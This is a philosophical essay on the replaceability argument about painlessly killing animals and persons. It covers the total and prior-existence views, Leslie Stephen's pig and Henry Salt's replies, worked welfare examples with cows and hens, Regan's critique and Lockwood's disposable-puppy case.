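# The replaceability argument about killing animals and persons

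## What the argument says and who it counts

According to the replaceability argument, creating a new being can fully make up for painlessly killing another, so long as the new life holds at least as much good as the victim had left. The argument began as a defence of eating meat. In 1896 the English essayist Leslie Stephen remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the argument its best-known formulation in *Practical Ethics* (first published in 1979; third edition, 2011). He accepted it for some animals but denied that it holds for beings who see themselves as having a future. Philosophers still dispute that division, partly because the argument also bears on newborn infants and on any choice between keeping someone alive and bringing someone new into the world.

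Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. When someone kills a being painlessly, the cost is the welfare that the being would have had in the rest of its life.
2. When someone creates a new being, the gain is the welfare in that being's life.
3. In the case at hand the gain is at least as large as the cost, the new being can exist only if the first one dies, and nobody else ends up better or worse off.
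4. Only the sum of welfare matters.
5. So it is permissible to kill the first being and create the second.

Welfare here means how well a life goes for the one living it. It can't be measured in units, but imagining units makes the arithmetic clear, and most of the disagreement is about whose welfare to add up. The definition in McMahan (2025), *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, compares the newcomer's whole life with only the *remaining* life of the victim, so an old dog with one good year left is much easier to replace than a puppy.

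Delon (2016), in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, distinguishes two ways a good life might offset an early death. In the first, each animal's own happy life makes up for its own early death. R. M. Hare argued this way, holding that a short happy life is better for an animal than no life at all. In the second, the death remains a harm to the animal that dies, but the good in other lives outweighs it from the standpoint of the world. The numbered steps take the second form. This form avoids a hard question that Hare's version raises, which is how existing can be better for an animal than never existing if, had it never existed, there would be no animal to be worse off. But this form requires that a benefit to one being can cancel a harm to another.

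Only sentient beings, those that can feel pleasure or pain, have welfare to lose, so the argument does not apply to felling an oak. Some sentient beings are also self-conscious, meaning they are aware of themselves as distinct individuals with a past and a future. Singer calls these beings persons, whatever their species, and the rest merely conscious. In his view, merely conscious beings are replaceable, but not persons.

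He argues as a utilitarian, someone who believes the right act is the one with the best consequences for all those it affects. Utilitarians disagree about what makes consequences good. Hedonistic utilitarians believe the right act produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, while preference utilitarians believe it best satisfies the preferences of those affected.

For the hedonist, a painless death is directly bad only because it prevents the pleasure the victim would have had. Whether the victim had plans makes no direct difference, because the victim does not live to feel them frustrated. In *Taking Life*, the book's chapter on killing animals, Singer (2011) compares sentient beings on this account to receptacles, so that breaking one does not matter if its contents pass to another without spilling. He adds that the comparison should not be taken too far, since pleasure, unlike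 a liquid, cannot exist outside a conscious being.

For a preference utilitarian, killing someone who wants to go on living thwarts that want, even though the victim is not around afterwards to mind. A merely conscious being has no such want. On Singer's account, its desires do not last through a night's sleep, so killing it painlessly thwarts no more of them than giving it an anaesthetic would. If satisfied preferences were all that mattered, the killing would therefore involve no loss for a replacement to make up for, which McMahan finds highly implausible. Singer avoids this result by saying that pleasure has value whether or not anyone wants it. So when the argument concerns a hen or a trout, its first step relies on a hedonist view of what death takes away, even when a preference utilitarian is making the argument.

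### Whose welfare goes into the sum

On the total view, all welfare counts, including that of beings who will exist only because of the choice at hand. On the prior-existence view, the only welfare that counts is that of beings who already exist or will exist whatever the agent chooses. McMahan thinks Singer's name for the second view is misleading because it suggests that only the living count. The view also fully counts someone who will be alive in 2100 regardless of what anyone does today.

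Suppose someone painlessly kills a being with 10 units of welfare left and replaces it with another whose life will hold 10 units. On the total view, the net change in welfare is −10 + 10 = 0, so the killing is permissible. On the prior-existence view, the loss of 10 still counts, but the new being's 10 units do not, because that being exists only as a result of the agent's choice. The result is −10, so the killing is wrong.

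The table extends the example. Each score is the difference from a baseline in which the first being lives and no new being comes into existence.

| What the agent does | Total view | Prior-existence view |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the first being, creates nobody | −10 | −10 |
| Kills the first being, creates one with 10 units | 0 | −10 |
| Kills the first being, creates one with 12 units | +2 | −10 |
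| Spares the first being, creates one with 10 units | +10 | 0 |
| Kills nobody, creates a child whose life holds −10 units | −10 | 0 |

If the newcomer has 12 units, the total view makes the killing obligatory rather than merely permissible, provided there is no better option, because utilitarians hold that one ought to do what has the best consequences. Delon notes that Hare's defence of animal husbandry has this stronger form, on which replacing animals is required whenever it produces the most good.

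The prior-existence view excludes a newcomer's welfare only until the newcomer exists. If the agent later kills it too, its remaining welfare counts in full. If an agent makes a hundred such replacements in a row, with each killing removing 10 units of welfare and each newcomer adding 10, the total view counts a net change of 0, but on the prior-existence view the agent has done wrong a hundred times.

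A utilitarian who has chosen between hedonism and preference utilitarianism must still choose which of the two sums to use. McMahan argues that this second choice decides whether a utilitarian must treat persons as replaceable. A hedonist who takes the prior-existence view has no more reason to accept replacement than a preference utilitarian who takes it. Singer thought that the kind of utilitarianism mattered too, and his case for this depends on whether satisfying a newly created preference adds anything to the sum.

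### Effects on everyone else

Real killings rarely resemble the one in the example. Slaughter often hurts. *Practical Ethics* mentions birds that pair for life, and cows that call for days after a farmer takes their calves. People who learn that others kill beings like them will also fear for their own future. A utilitarian counts all these harms, which in practice may be enough to condemn most killing.

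Philosophers debating replaceability set aside effects on others because including them would obscure whether one life can make up for the loss of another. A hedonist might condemn murder only because it frightens the neighbours. Singer admits there is something odd in objecting to murder because of its effect on others, and the objection no longer applies if the murderer keeps the killing secret. If the example included fear and grief, a verdict against replacement might rest entirely on them, and we would learn nothing about the victim's loss. Benefits to third parties must be excluded for the same reason. If the diner's enjoyment counted, a slightly less happy animal could make up for the loss of the one killed.

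The assumption sets aside pain, grief and other effects, so we have to add them back in before applying any verdict to an actual farm. Utilitarians also have a reason not to act on the verdict even where it seems to hold. Hare distinguished critical thinking, in which one may consider strange cases with all the facts known, from the intuitive rules that people should live by, because in life they are hurried, biased and short of information. A utilitarian can thus grant that a secret, painless replacement would do no harm in a hypothetical case and still teach everyone a flat rule against killing people who want to live. That rule protects people well enough in practice, but it doesn't answer the theoretical question, since the utilitarian still concedes that the argument is right about the hypothetical case.

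### Room for only one

If both beings can live, the agent can spare the first and create the second. This scores +10 on the total view, while killing the first and creating the second scores 0. Killing is worse by 10 units on either view, so the argument gives neither a reason to kill nor an excuse for it. The argument applies only when the first being must die to free the space or feed for the newcomer.

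In *Against Animal Replaceability*, Miguel uses the example of a lynx that was shot in November 2017 after escaping from an animal park in Wales. If a cub with an equally good life ahead of it then arrived at the park, its welfare would make up for the welfare lost, but it would not justify the shooting, because the cub would have come anyway. Shooting the duck in *Practical Ethics* fails for a different reason. It ends one pleasant life without starting another, unless the ducks are already as numerous as their food supply allows. Chickens that a farmer could not afford to rear if nobody ate them do meet the condition that killing one animal makes another's life possible. Singer says that the argument appears to justify killing them, provided that they live pleasantly, have no sense of their own future and die painlessly, and that their deaths do not disturb the rest of the flock.

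It is less clear how strictly to read "can exist only if". The money to feed an old hen while a young one grows up usually exists, but the farmer has other uses for it. Miguel requires that the better alternative be inaccessible to the agent, so the answer depends on who is choosing. A smallholder on thin margins may only be able to keep the old hen or replace her, while a rich country could also pay to keep retired hens alive as young ones are raised.

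Miguel also argues that the new animal never compensates for the killing, even on the total view. A good result can justify an act only if it is a consequence of that act. But killing a hen does not by itself produce another hen; someone also has to breed, hatch and feed one. Miguel proposes that what follows from a sequence of acts is not a consequence of any single act in it, so the new hen's welfare has no bearing on whether the killing was permissible. He says a machine that kills and breeds at the press of a button would not avoid this problem, since somebody had to set it up.

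The proposal has some independent appeal. Without it, someone could make your rescue of a drowning man wrong by resolving to kill another man if you succeeded. Still, it seems to me to settle less than it is meant to. A farmer chooses between running the farm with replacement and not running it, rather than choosing the killing in isolation. If utilitarians may judge that whole plan, the new hen's welfare counts again. Miguel replies that they would first need to explain how the rightness of a plan relates to the rightness of each act in it. That is a fair demand, but a defender of replacement may be able to meet it.

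### The price of each view

One objection to the total view is that it permits replacement. If only welfare counts, and the welfare of possible beings counts in full, then painlessly killing a being is permissible when it makes room for an equally happy new one. On the hedonistic version, this holds for adult humans too, side effects aside.

The total view has a second problem, unrelated to killing. *Practical Ethics* describes a couple deciding whether to have children. The advantages and disadvantages for themselves and everyone else cancel out, and the children would probably enjoy their lives. On the total view, the children's future pleasure is a significant reason to have them. Singer doubts that many couples would agree, and the prior-existence view fits their reaction much better.

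The prior-existence view is hard to accept when the future life would be terrible. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive now will inherit a genetic defect, live in misery and die before its second birthday. The child will exist only if they choose to conceive it, so the prior-existence view doesn't count its suffering, just as it doesn't count the pleasure of a happy newcomer. Effects on the parents or the hospital still count, but on this view the child's own suffering gives the couple no reason not to conceive it. Delon observes that breeding an animal with a painful inherited condition raises the same difficulty.

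A defender of this view can reply that once the child exists, its suffering counts, and the parents ought then to end its life. Singer says this is perhaps the best available answer, but that "it is not very good". It implies that the parents would do nothing wrong in conceiving a child they knew they would be obliged to kill. Where euthanasia is a crime, they may also have an overriding reason not to kill the child, who would then suffer, perhaps for decades. On this view, they would still have done nothing wrong, and McMahan counts this among his reasons for rejecting it.

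The prior-existence view blocks replacement by holding that a possible being's happiness gives no one a reason to create it, since nobody is worse off for never having existed. But the same reasoning, applied to misery, removes the reason against creating a child who would be miserable. Most people seem to believe that the prospect of misery is a reason not to create someone, while the prospect of happiness is no reason to create anyone. Philosophers call this the asymmetry, and some have tried to derive it. Bader's *The asymmetry* tries to do so with two principles. It explains the lack of a reason to create happy people by the idea that an act must affect someone for better or worse, and it rules out creating miserable people by a separate requirement of structural consistency.

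In the first edition of his book, Singer tentatively suggested a compromise, using the total view for merely conscious beings and the prior-existence view for self-conscious ones, but he dropped it in the second, as Persson's *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009) recounts. Later, in a discussion of human extinction in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that someone who leans towards the prior-existence view should allow for being mistaken and give a possible future life some weight, say 10 per cent of what a similar existing life gets. With that figure, the miserable child in the example scores −1 instead of 0, so there is at least some reason not to conceive it. Replacing one being with one other now scores −9. Replacing it with ten others, each with 10 units, scores 0, and with eleven the score is positive, which favours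 the killing.

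## Leslie Stephen's pig

The first people to defend meat eating along these lines wrote long before anyone distinguished the total view from the prior-existence view, and their arguments differed. In a 1789 passage that Delon reprints, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote that if people did nothing worse to animals than eat them, there would be good reason to let them carry on, because "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse". He argued that animals do not spend years dreading their deaths, as people do, and that a butcher can kill them more quickly and less painfully than nature would. But he saw no reason to let people torment animals, and the same passage leads up to his famous question about them, "Can they suffer?"

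Bentham's version doesn't depend on replacing the animal, because he thought the animal lost nothing by dying. That is hard to reconcile with his own hedonism, since an ox that dies at two loses whatever it would have enjoyed at three. A hedonist who counts that loss has to find a gain to offset it, and later writers found one in the animals that exist only because people want to use them.

An early example of the argument comes from an 1883 House of Commons debate. Sir Herbert Maxwell, defending pigeon-shooting, argued that a blue rock pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster replied that the House had to consider a blue rock in existence, not a blue rock before existence. Henry Salt, who campaigned for vegetarianism and animal rights, recalled the exchange in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (1923).

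D. G. Ritchie, professor of logic and metaphysics at St Andrews, used the same reasoning about food in *Natural Rights* (1895), where he was answering Salt's book on animals' rights. He wrote that "it has been well said" that if all the world were Jews there would be no pigs, and he asked whether there would be any well-kept sheep or cattle if all the world were vegetarians. He seems to have been repeating someone, most likely Stephen, whose remark about the pig and the demand for bacon appeared in a book the following year. Most of that book consisted of reprints, and the essay containing the remark, *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, had come out in the *Contemporary Review* in August 1893. If the pig was already in that version, Ritchie was probably quoting him.

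The essay is mainly about evolution. The biologist T. H. Huxley had argued that morality must fight against the struggle for existence, and Stephen replied that morality grows out of it. A wolf eats every sheep it meets, but people can see that they benefit from keeping sheep alive and breeding as many as they want. Stephen sees this as a kind of alliance that helps both people and livestock. The pig dies early, but Stephen writes in *Social Rights and Duties* (1896) that it "makes a good bargain of it" because it gets a good sty, food every day, and attendants with the strongest possible interest in its health.

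Salt answered him twice that year. In June, *Mr Leslie Stephen as Moralist* (Salt, 1896) objected that a father could claim the right to eat his children on the same grounds. In December, in *The Philosopher and the Pig*, Salt imagined Stephen passing a butcher's window at Christmas and congratulating the carcase. Stephen reflects that he has been a benefactor to this pig by eating some of its predecessor, and will be a benefactor to some unborn pig by eating some of this one. The joke is closer to the modern replaceability argument than anything Stephen wrote, since the pig in Stephen's own argument only makes a bargain for itself. Salt gave the argument its lasting nickname, the logic of the larder, in *The Humanities of Diet* (1914).

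### Does the pig gain?

Stephen claimed that the pig gains from being bred. A few sentences later, he claimed that killing off wolves to make room for sheep would let the planet support more life, which anyone but a pessimist would consider a gain. The first claim is about what is good for a particular animal, and the second is about which of two worlds is better. A person can accept either one and reject the other.

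Salt's best-known reply denies that breeding a pig benefits it. A farmer who treats a sick pig benefits it, because it would have been worse off without the treatment. Breeding a pig cannot benefit it in this way, because a pig that was never bred would have had no level of welfare at all, not even zero. Hare's defence of animal husbandry faces the same problem. In the 1914 version, which Delon quotes, Salt allowed that a living person may be glad to have lived, but said that the person needs the "terra firma of existence" to argue from, and that anyone who argues "as if from the abyss of the non-existent" is talking nonsense.

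Hare, who taught Singer at Oxford, still thought Stephen's comparison sensible. He said that happy people are glad they exist, so presumably they are comparing their existence with the possibility of not existing. Hare would prefer the life of a trout in a small English fish farm to that of almost any wild fish, and to non-existence. But Salt had already conceded that happy people are glad they exist. Hare has to show that never hatching would have been worse *for the trout*, and his preference, as someone already alive, does not show this.

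A more modest defense of Stephen relies on the view, held by some philosophers, that existence can be what Delon calls an absolute benefit. On this view, a happy pig's life is good for the pig, which does not require that the pig be better off than if it had never existed. This seems right, but it does not show that the pig got a good bargain. Someone who makes a good bargain ends up better off than if they had refused, and the pig had no such alternative. It also remains an open question whether an absolute benefit can make up for a harm such as an early death. Delon adds that an animal's preference for living over never having lived may count just as much against killing it.

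Stephen's phrase about the pig's "interest" in the demand for bacon also has a problem of timing. Before the pig exists, there is nobody to have the interest. Once it exists, demand has already given it whatever benefit comes from being bred. After that, demand pays for both its feed and its slaughter. The living pig would be best off if nobody wanted bacon and the farmer kept feeding it anyway, but no farm could afford that for long.

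Salt's second objection does not depend on any view about non-existence. Even if being born were a benefit, conferring it would not entitle anyone to kill the recipient. In *The Philosopher and the Pig*, the pig protests that it never agreed to be butchered in return for being given life, and the example of the father makes the same point about people. A defender might reply that the father would have had his children anyway, while the farmer breeds pigs only to kill them. But a father who had children solely to eat them would have no better excuse. If the example of the father does not persuade a utilitarian, it will be because utilitarians ask only which action does the most good, not what anyone is entitled to do.

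Salt's point about comparison also applies to miserable lives. If being created cannot make anyone better off, it cannot make anyone worse off either, so breeding a sow whose life is nothing but misery does not harm her. Salt could still condemn the way farmers house and kill her, but he could not say that it would have been better for her never to have been born. The prior-existence view faces the same difficulty.

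### Does the world gain?

Salt's reply has little force against Stephen's second claim. Saying that a world with a thousand happy pigs is better than a world without them compares two worlds, and doesn't require imagining a pig waiting in the abyss. Delon notes that replacement can be worse for each cow and still better for the world. A critic who rejects this has to deny that extra happy lives make the world better, which is a claim about value, not about whether the comparison makes sense.

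On the second claim, however, the pig no longer has a special interest in the demand for bacon, which was part of what made Stephen's remark memorable. Raising pigs is just one of many ways to add happiness to the world, so a defender of bacon has to show that pigs are a good use of the land, grain and money.

Singer changed his mind about this second claim. In the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), he agreed with Salt. According to Delon, he changed his view while writing *Practical Ethics*, under the influence of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in the late 1970s that people can act wrongly without harming anyone in particular. In the third edition, Singer quotes Salt's warning never to argue from the abyss and asks why we shouldn't.

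Singer answers with an example about climate policy, adapted from Parfit. A society can go on burning the cheapest fuel, which makes life slightly better for the people now alive, their children and perhaps their grandchildren. Life will then be much worse for several centuries, though still worth living. Or the society can give up fossil fuels quickly, which makes life slightly worse for the first few generations. People will travel differently, work in different places and have children with different partners depending on the policy, so after a century or two the two policies will have led to populations made up of different individuals. If the society chooses cheap fuel, the people of the twenty-third century cannot complain that it made them worse off, because they would never have existed under the other policy. Singer thinks the choice would still be wrong, and he argues that the only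 way to explain why is to compare the lives people will have with the lives that other people would have had.

This is a good reason to reject Salt's advice as a general rule, but it gives less support to Stephen's claim about the pig. Singer's example depends on nobody in it being better or worse off for having come into existence, so it doesn't answer Salt's objection to the pig's bargain. Both policies also lead to a future with people in it, and the choice determines how well those people live. The philosopher Leslie Francis, in a published response to Singer's chapter, doubts that the case for sustainability rests on any value in bringing additional people into existence, and asks readers to consider how such a value would affect the population problem. One can believe that whoever lives in the twenty-third century should live well without believing that there should be as many of them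 as possible. Stephen's claim that more life is a gain requires something like the second belief. Singer goes on to defend a belief of this kind, but he needs a separate argument for it.

Singer (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, accepted that in particular circumstances there may be no direct utilitarian objection to eating some kinds of animals. He denied that people who buy meat from ordinary shops are in those circumstances, and he repeated a warning from his 1975 book that people who kill animals just because they like the taste will come to see animals as things to use. When keeping meat affordable then means making the animals' conditions a little worse, they will not look at the change very critically, and a series of such changes leads to the factory farm. Singer admitted that he had criticised slippery-slope arguments about euthanasia, and said that one must judge in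 each case whether the slope is real. His warning is a prediction about how meat eaters behave, so it gives a reason to be wary of even the best farms but does not show that replacement is wrong.

### The return of the bargain

Stephen's argument came back with the movement for humane and pasture-based farming. Singer names two of the argument's popular defenders, the American writer Michael Pollan, in *The Omnivore's Dilemma* (2006), and the British chef Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall, whose *River Cottage Meat Book* came out in 2004. They recommend eating less meat and buying it from farmers whose animals live outdoors, eat a more natural diet and keep company with each other.

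Pollan also counted the species as a beneficiary of the bargain. He wrote that chickens depend on their human predators for their well-being, though perhaps "Chicken – the species" does so rather than the individual bird. He thought that granting chickens a right to life would be the surest way to make them extinct. Like Stephen, he treats domestication as an arrangement that benefits both sides. But a species has no experiences, so its survival cannot be part of a sum of welfare, and anyone who wants to count it must argue that species or breeds are valuable in themselves. Delon points out that this claim is controversial, as is Pollan's assumption that small populations could not survive in sanctuaries or in the wild. Even if Pollan were right on both counts, saving the chicken from extinction would take some thousands of birds, not the billions that people eat.

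Pollan and Fearnley-Whittingstall both condemn factory farming, and their position commits them to doing so. Singer observes that animals in modern factory farms are so crowded and confined that their lives seem more of a burden to them than a benefit. On the total view, a customer who causes a farmer to raise another such animal makes the world worse, and replacing that animal with one like it makes the world worse again. Anyone who praises meat eaters for adding happy pigs to the world must therefore also blame them for adding miserable ones.

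How much of the argument this leaves depends on which lives are worth living. Stephen imagined a pig with a good sty and plenty to eat, perhaps a little too fat for comfort. Salt replied that real pigs lived in filth and died barbarously, and he thought even a clean sty would not be enough. In *Have Animals Rights?* he compared the stall-fed ox with the wild bison, and argued that no material comforts can make up for preventing an animal from living its natural life. A hedonist will accept this only so far as the ox feels the lack. The ox may feel it a good deal, since boredom is unpleasant, and Singer's 1980 paper lists a pig's interest in moving freely and mixing with other pigs alongside its interest in avoiding boredom. But a contented ox that has never known anything else is a harder case for Salt, and the factory-farm objection does not apply to it.

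### Happy mice and hungry people

Singer's next objection applies even if the animals are happy. If it is good to create happy beings, then presumably it is good for the planet to hold as many of them as it can. Small animals need less food and space than large ones. So the argument for eating pork seems to require replacing the cattle, the pigs and almost all human beings with a much larger number of happy mice.

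A defender of meat can avoid the conclusion that raising mice is better than raising pigs by explaining why happy people are better than the greatest possible number of happy animals. But then the argument supports growing plants, because land can feed more people with crops than with animals, except where it is suitable only for pasture.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the number of animals is not the same as the amount of welfare. A human brain weighs about 1,300 grams, a cow's over 400, and a chicken's only a few. If the amount of pleasure and pain an animal can have depends at all on the size of its nervous system, a thousand mice may not have more total welfare than one cow, and a defender could claim that the best mixture of species includes farm animals. That claim would at least need an argument, which Stephen did not offer.

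Another weakness is that a shopper who gives up beef does not cause more people, or more mice, to exist. On the total view an act is wrong only if the agent could have done something better, and a single shopper cannot bring about a world of ten billion vegetarians. The objection is therefore stronger against a policy of promoting meat than against a single purchase. Singer's 1980 paper has a version that avoids this problem because it concerns people who already exist. He argued that if people in rich countries ate less meat, they would release enormous quantities of grain and soybeans for malnourished people who cannot outbid factory farmers for them. That benefit matters on the prior-existence view too, though it depends on the food reaching the hungry.

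Both points are compatible with raising sheep on hillsides too steep to plough. Hare thought traditional farming could do the most good in places where growing crops is impractical, and the land objection gives no reason to disagree.

### Counting the animals

Stephen assumed that demand for meat increases the number of animals. Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan tested this in a 2005 paper. They compared the farm animals that a diet adds with the wild animals it removes, because farmers who grow feed or graze cattle take over land where other animals would have lived. Delon cites the paper for the point that the type of farming affects how many animals live on the land, what kinds they are, and how well they live.

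Whether eating meat increases the total number of animals depends on which wild animals one counts. When Matheny and Chan counted only birds and mammals, eating chicken increased the total, while eating other meats reduced it. Chickens are small, so a given weight of chicken meat requires many more animals than the same weight of beef. When they also counted cold-blooded animals such as reptiles and amphibians, which are far more numerous, livestock's use of land reduced the total. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a hectare of maize feeds 1,000 hens and replaced woodland that held 100 birds and mammals and 5,000 frogs and lizards. The change adds 900 animals if one counts only birds and mammals, but removes 4,100 if one also counts the frogs and lizards.

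Poultry, the one meat that does well on the narrower count, comes mostly from intensive sheds, where the birds' lives are least likely to be worth living. Matheny and Chan concluded that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living, and that others prevent a significant number of wild animals from existing. They added that even if neither were true, the resources used to produce meat, eggs and milk could bring far more animals into existence in some other way. Keeping mice, for example, would add more happy animals to the world than buying bacon.

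These results depend on the type of land converted. Temperate forest produces roughly 1,250 grams of carbon in new plant growth per square metre each year, and cultivated land about 650, so clearing forest for crops leaves much less for wild animals to eat, even before people and livestock take their share. Temperate grassland is about as productive as cropland, so the loss of wild animals may be much smaller where farmers plough up grassland, which is probably the more common case in the United States.

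They also depend on how much a frog counts compared with a hen. Most fish, amphibians and reptiles have brains that weigh well under a gram, so weighting animals by brain size would greatly shrink the wild total. If insects and other invertebrates feel nothing, farm animals would then probably outweigh wild ones. If insects do feel something, they are so numerous that they could outweigh all other animals combined.

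A deeper difficulty is that Matheny and Chan assumed wild animals' lives are worth living. Some advocates for animals believe that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, since most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully. If they are right, replacing a forest with a feedlot may reduce suffering overall, and meat would do good by preventing wild animals from existing. This would be a version of the logic of the larder that neither Stephen nor Salt would have welcomed. But the evidence for this pessimism is weaker than it sounds, because even a short life consists mostly of time spent not dying, and the animals that die youngest tend to have the simplest nervous systems. Stephen wrote that more life on the planet would be a gain to those "who are not pessimists". On his second claim, the case for bacon still depends on that condition, both for the animals on the farm and for the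 ones it displaces.

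## A contented farm animal killed and replaced

A simpler example leaves out conditions on real farms and other possible uses of the land, which caused much of the trouble with Stephen's bargain. A pasture grows enough grass for one cow at a time. The cow is content, and each year of her life is worth 1 unit of welfare to her. If nobody kills her, she will live to 15. The farmer can keep her until then, or can kill her painlessly at three, replace her with a new calf, and repeat this every three years.

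Over 15 years, the one long-lived cow has 15 units, and the five short-lived cows have 3 each, which also makes 15. But the first of the five loses the 12 units she would have had between the ages of three and 15.

### One cow or five

On the total view, the farmer may choose either plan. According to Delon, Hare thought about farming in these terms, asking how many animals of each species, including humans, people ought to bring into existence, and measuring the answer in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by how good they are. Both plans yield 15 such years. Replacing the cow every year or every five years would give the same total, which falls only when the pasture is empty.

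On the prior-existence view, the farmer does wrong by killing the first cow, because the cow loses 12 units and her successors' lives do not offset that loss. The same goes for each later cow. If all five would otherwise have lived to 15, their losses total 60 units, four times what the pasture can yield in that time. The farmer could not have prevented all of that loss, because the pasture could not have fed five cows into old age at once. A defender of the total view will say that this makes adding up the cows' losses misleading. A defender of the prior-existence view can answer that the farmer only ever decides about the one cow on the pasture.

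The example also does not quite fit the usual definition of replaceability, which compares one death with one new life. The first cow has 12 units left when she dies, and each calf that follows gets only 3, so it takes four successors over another 12 years to make up for her loss. If the farmer sells up after the second cow and nobody grazes the pasture again, the total is 6 instead of 15, and the killings have made the world worse on the total view as well.

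So far a year has been worth the same at any age. The table gives the totals if some years are better than others.

| What each year is worth | One cow living to 15 | Five cows dying at three | What the first of the five loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year 1 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| First three years 2, later years 1 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| First year 0, later years 1 | 14 | 10 | 12 |

On the total view, the farmer may keep or replace the cow in the first row, ought to replace her in the second, and ought to keep her in the third. The view's general rule is that the farmer should kill a cow as soon as her next year would be worth less than the average year of the cows that could graze the same land in succession. In the second row, a healthy cow has 12 good years ahead of her on her third birthday, as in the first row, but the farmer ought to kill her because a calf would enjoy the grass more. On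 the prior-existence view, only the last column matters, and it is the same in every row.

It is hard to say which row comes closest to a real herd. Calves play more than old cows do. But Delon quotes a point by Singer and his co-author Jim Mason that even humanely raised cattle die very young, when they might have lived several more years and matured, mated and, if female, cared for their young. An animal that dies at three misses those pleasures. Laying hens lose a larger share of their lives. *Can Killing an Animal Be Compensated For* (Davis 2020) reports figures from the Australian campaigner Patty Mark, on which commercial free-range hens die at 18 months to two years, although a hen's natural lifespan is eight to ten years. Replacement also means more deaths, and if each one involves even a little fear, five deaths will usually do more harm than one. There may be exceptions, because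 a cow that dies of old age may die slowly.

### Death and dreamless sleep

Singer thinks the farmer may replace the cow if she is merely conscious because such an animal, he says, has no desires that outlast a night's sleep and wakes with no awareness of having existed before. Suppose someone kills a group of these animals while they are unconscious and replaces them with the same number of others, who will exist only if the first group dies. Singer argues that for beings like these "birth and death cancel each other out", because from their point of view the replacement is no different from the same animals losing consciousness and regaining it.

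Singer claims only that merely conscious beings come closer to fitting the image of a receptacle, because their preferences are more immediate, and that self-conscious beings do not fit it at all. To support this, he imagines being each kind of creature in turn. Only as a self-conscious being could he want to finish his studies, have children or just go on living. So only then would he lose more by dying than by temporarily losing consciousness.

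In a published response to the chapter, the philosopher David Sztybel objected that an animal loses a few hours of good experience when it is temporarily unconscious, but loses all the rest when it dies. The animal has a future even if it doesn't know that, and people who do know can act in its interest. We already do this when we give a dog an anaesthetic before surgery, although the dog neither expects the pain nor understands the drug. Singer replied that a merely conscious animal can want to get away from a pain it feels now, but by definition cannot want a future without pain. He added that he was not sure such an animal has any interest in continued life, or at least any that we couldn't equally ascribe to a possible animal that would enjoy its life if created.

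That last remark seems to me to show how much the comparison with sleep takes for granted. If a cow is killed in her sleep and replaced, a different cow has the morning on the grass that she would have had. The swap is harmless only if a cow's future is hers only when she has some idea of it, and people who look after animals don't behave as if this were true. A vet who vaccinates a calf against a painful disease seems to do it for that calf's sake, though the calf has no thought of next month. Singer can say that the pain would be bad whichever calf felt it, which is reason enough to vaccinate. But then sparing another calf the same pain would do just as well, and the vet would not be acting for this calf's sake. McMahan takes a middle view, that such an animal has an interest in its own future, though a very weak one.

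### The cup and its contents

Tom Regan, an American philosopher who argued that animals have rights, used the receptacle image to criticize utilitarianism in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He said utilitarians treat an animal like a cup that can hold something sweet or bitter, valuing the contents but not the cup itself. Regan thought an animal has a value of its own, which does not depend on how pleasant its life is, if it has beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and some sense of its own future. He argued that such an animal has a claim to respectful treatment, and that killing it to make room for another violates that claim, however happy the replacement may be.

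Singer's point that pleasure cannot exist outside a conscious being answers part of this accusation, since it means pleasure cannot be poured from one animal into another like liquid between cups. But the accusation does not depend on pleasure being separable in this way. Even if every pleasure belongs to a particular cow, on the total view it does not matter which cow.

Singer's other reply concerned method. Regan had recommended a theory of rights in an earlier article, partly on the ground that utilitarianism does not give vegetarians enough support. In his 1980 paper, Singer replied that we should reason from a sound theory to a verdict about the cow, rather than choose a theory for its verdict. He said it would be a mistake for him to give up utilitarianism because he could not deduce vegetarianism from it. He thought the Victorian philosopher William Whewell had made the same kind of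 mistake by rejecting utilitarianism because it might require people to sacrifice human happiness to the pleasure of pigs and geese. Someone who is surer that killing the cow is wrong than of any theory will not find this persuasive, but their disagreement with Singer is then mainly about method rather than animals.

Sztybel tried to reach a conclusion like Regan's without relying on intuition. He argued that things matter only to sentient beings, so whoever seeks what is best must honour what is best for each sentient being, and must not act for the sake of a mere thing such as total happiness. Singer asked why seeking what is best should mean honouring the beings that already exist, rather than creating more beings who would have good lives. He thought this question especially hard to answer when the existing being is not aware that it is the same being that existed an hour ago. Pluhar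 (1990), in *Utilitarian killing, replacement, and rights*, examined several utilitarian answers, including one that makes room for moral rights, and concluded that utilitarians cannot escape the objection.

Regan was confident that his description fitted normal mammals aged a year or more, which includes the three-year-old cow, but it is less clear that it fits a hen or a trout. He did not claim that an animal must meet the description to have value of its own, and he thought people should give unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. But he gave no comparable argument for animals that fail to meet it.

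### Disposable puppies

In 1979 the Oxford philosopher Michael Lockwood published a reply to Singer that moved the question from farm animals to pets. He imagined families who enjoy having a puppy, like it less as it gets older, and never know what to do with it when they go on holiday. A company called Disposapup Ltd rears and house-trains puppies, delivers them, takes them back before the holiday, kills them painlessly and has new ones ready when the family comes home. Each puppy has a short and very happy life that it would not have had without the company. Lockwood saw nothing in Singer's view that would make the practice directly wrong.

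This case is the same as the second row of the table, but with dogs. If puppies are happier than old dogs, then on the total view families that replace their old dogs with puppies are doing something good, and a family that keeps the same dog for 12 years has to justify doing so.

One reply is that people who treat dogs this way will become careless of them. Singer made the same prediction about people who eat animals, and it may well be right, but Lockwood could add that the customers adore each puppy until the day they leave. A dialogue Singer later wrote for J. M. Coetzee's *The Lives of Animals* suggests that he would not rely on the family's feelings in that case. In it, he asks his daughter what would be wrong with painlessly killing their dog Max and getting a puppy instead, and tells her that the family's distress would be a side effect of the killing and not what made it wrong. Davis,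 who campaigned for farmed birds, quotes the exchange and objects that it makes Max a side effect of his own death. She also mentions the betrayal of an animal that trusted the family, which a sum of welfare leaves out because Max would never find out.

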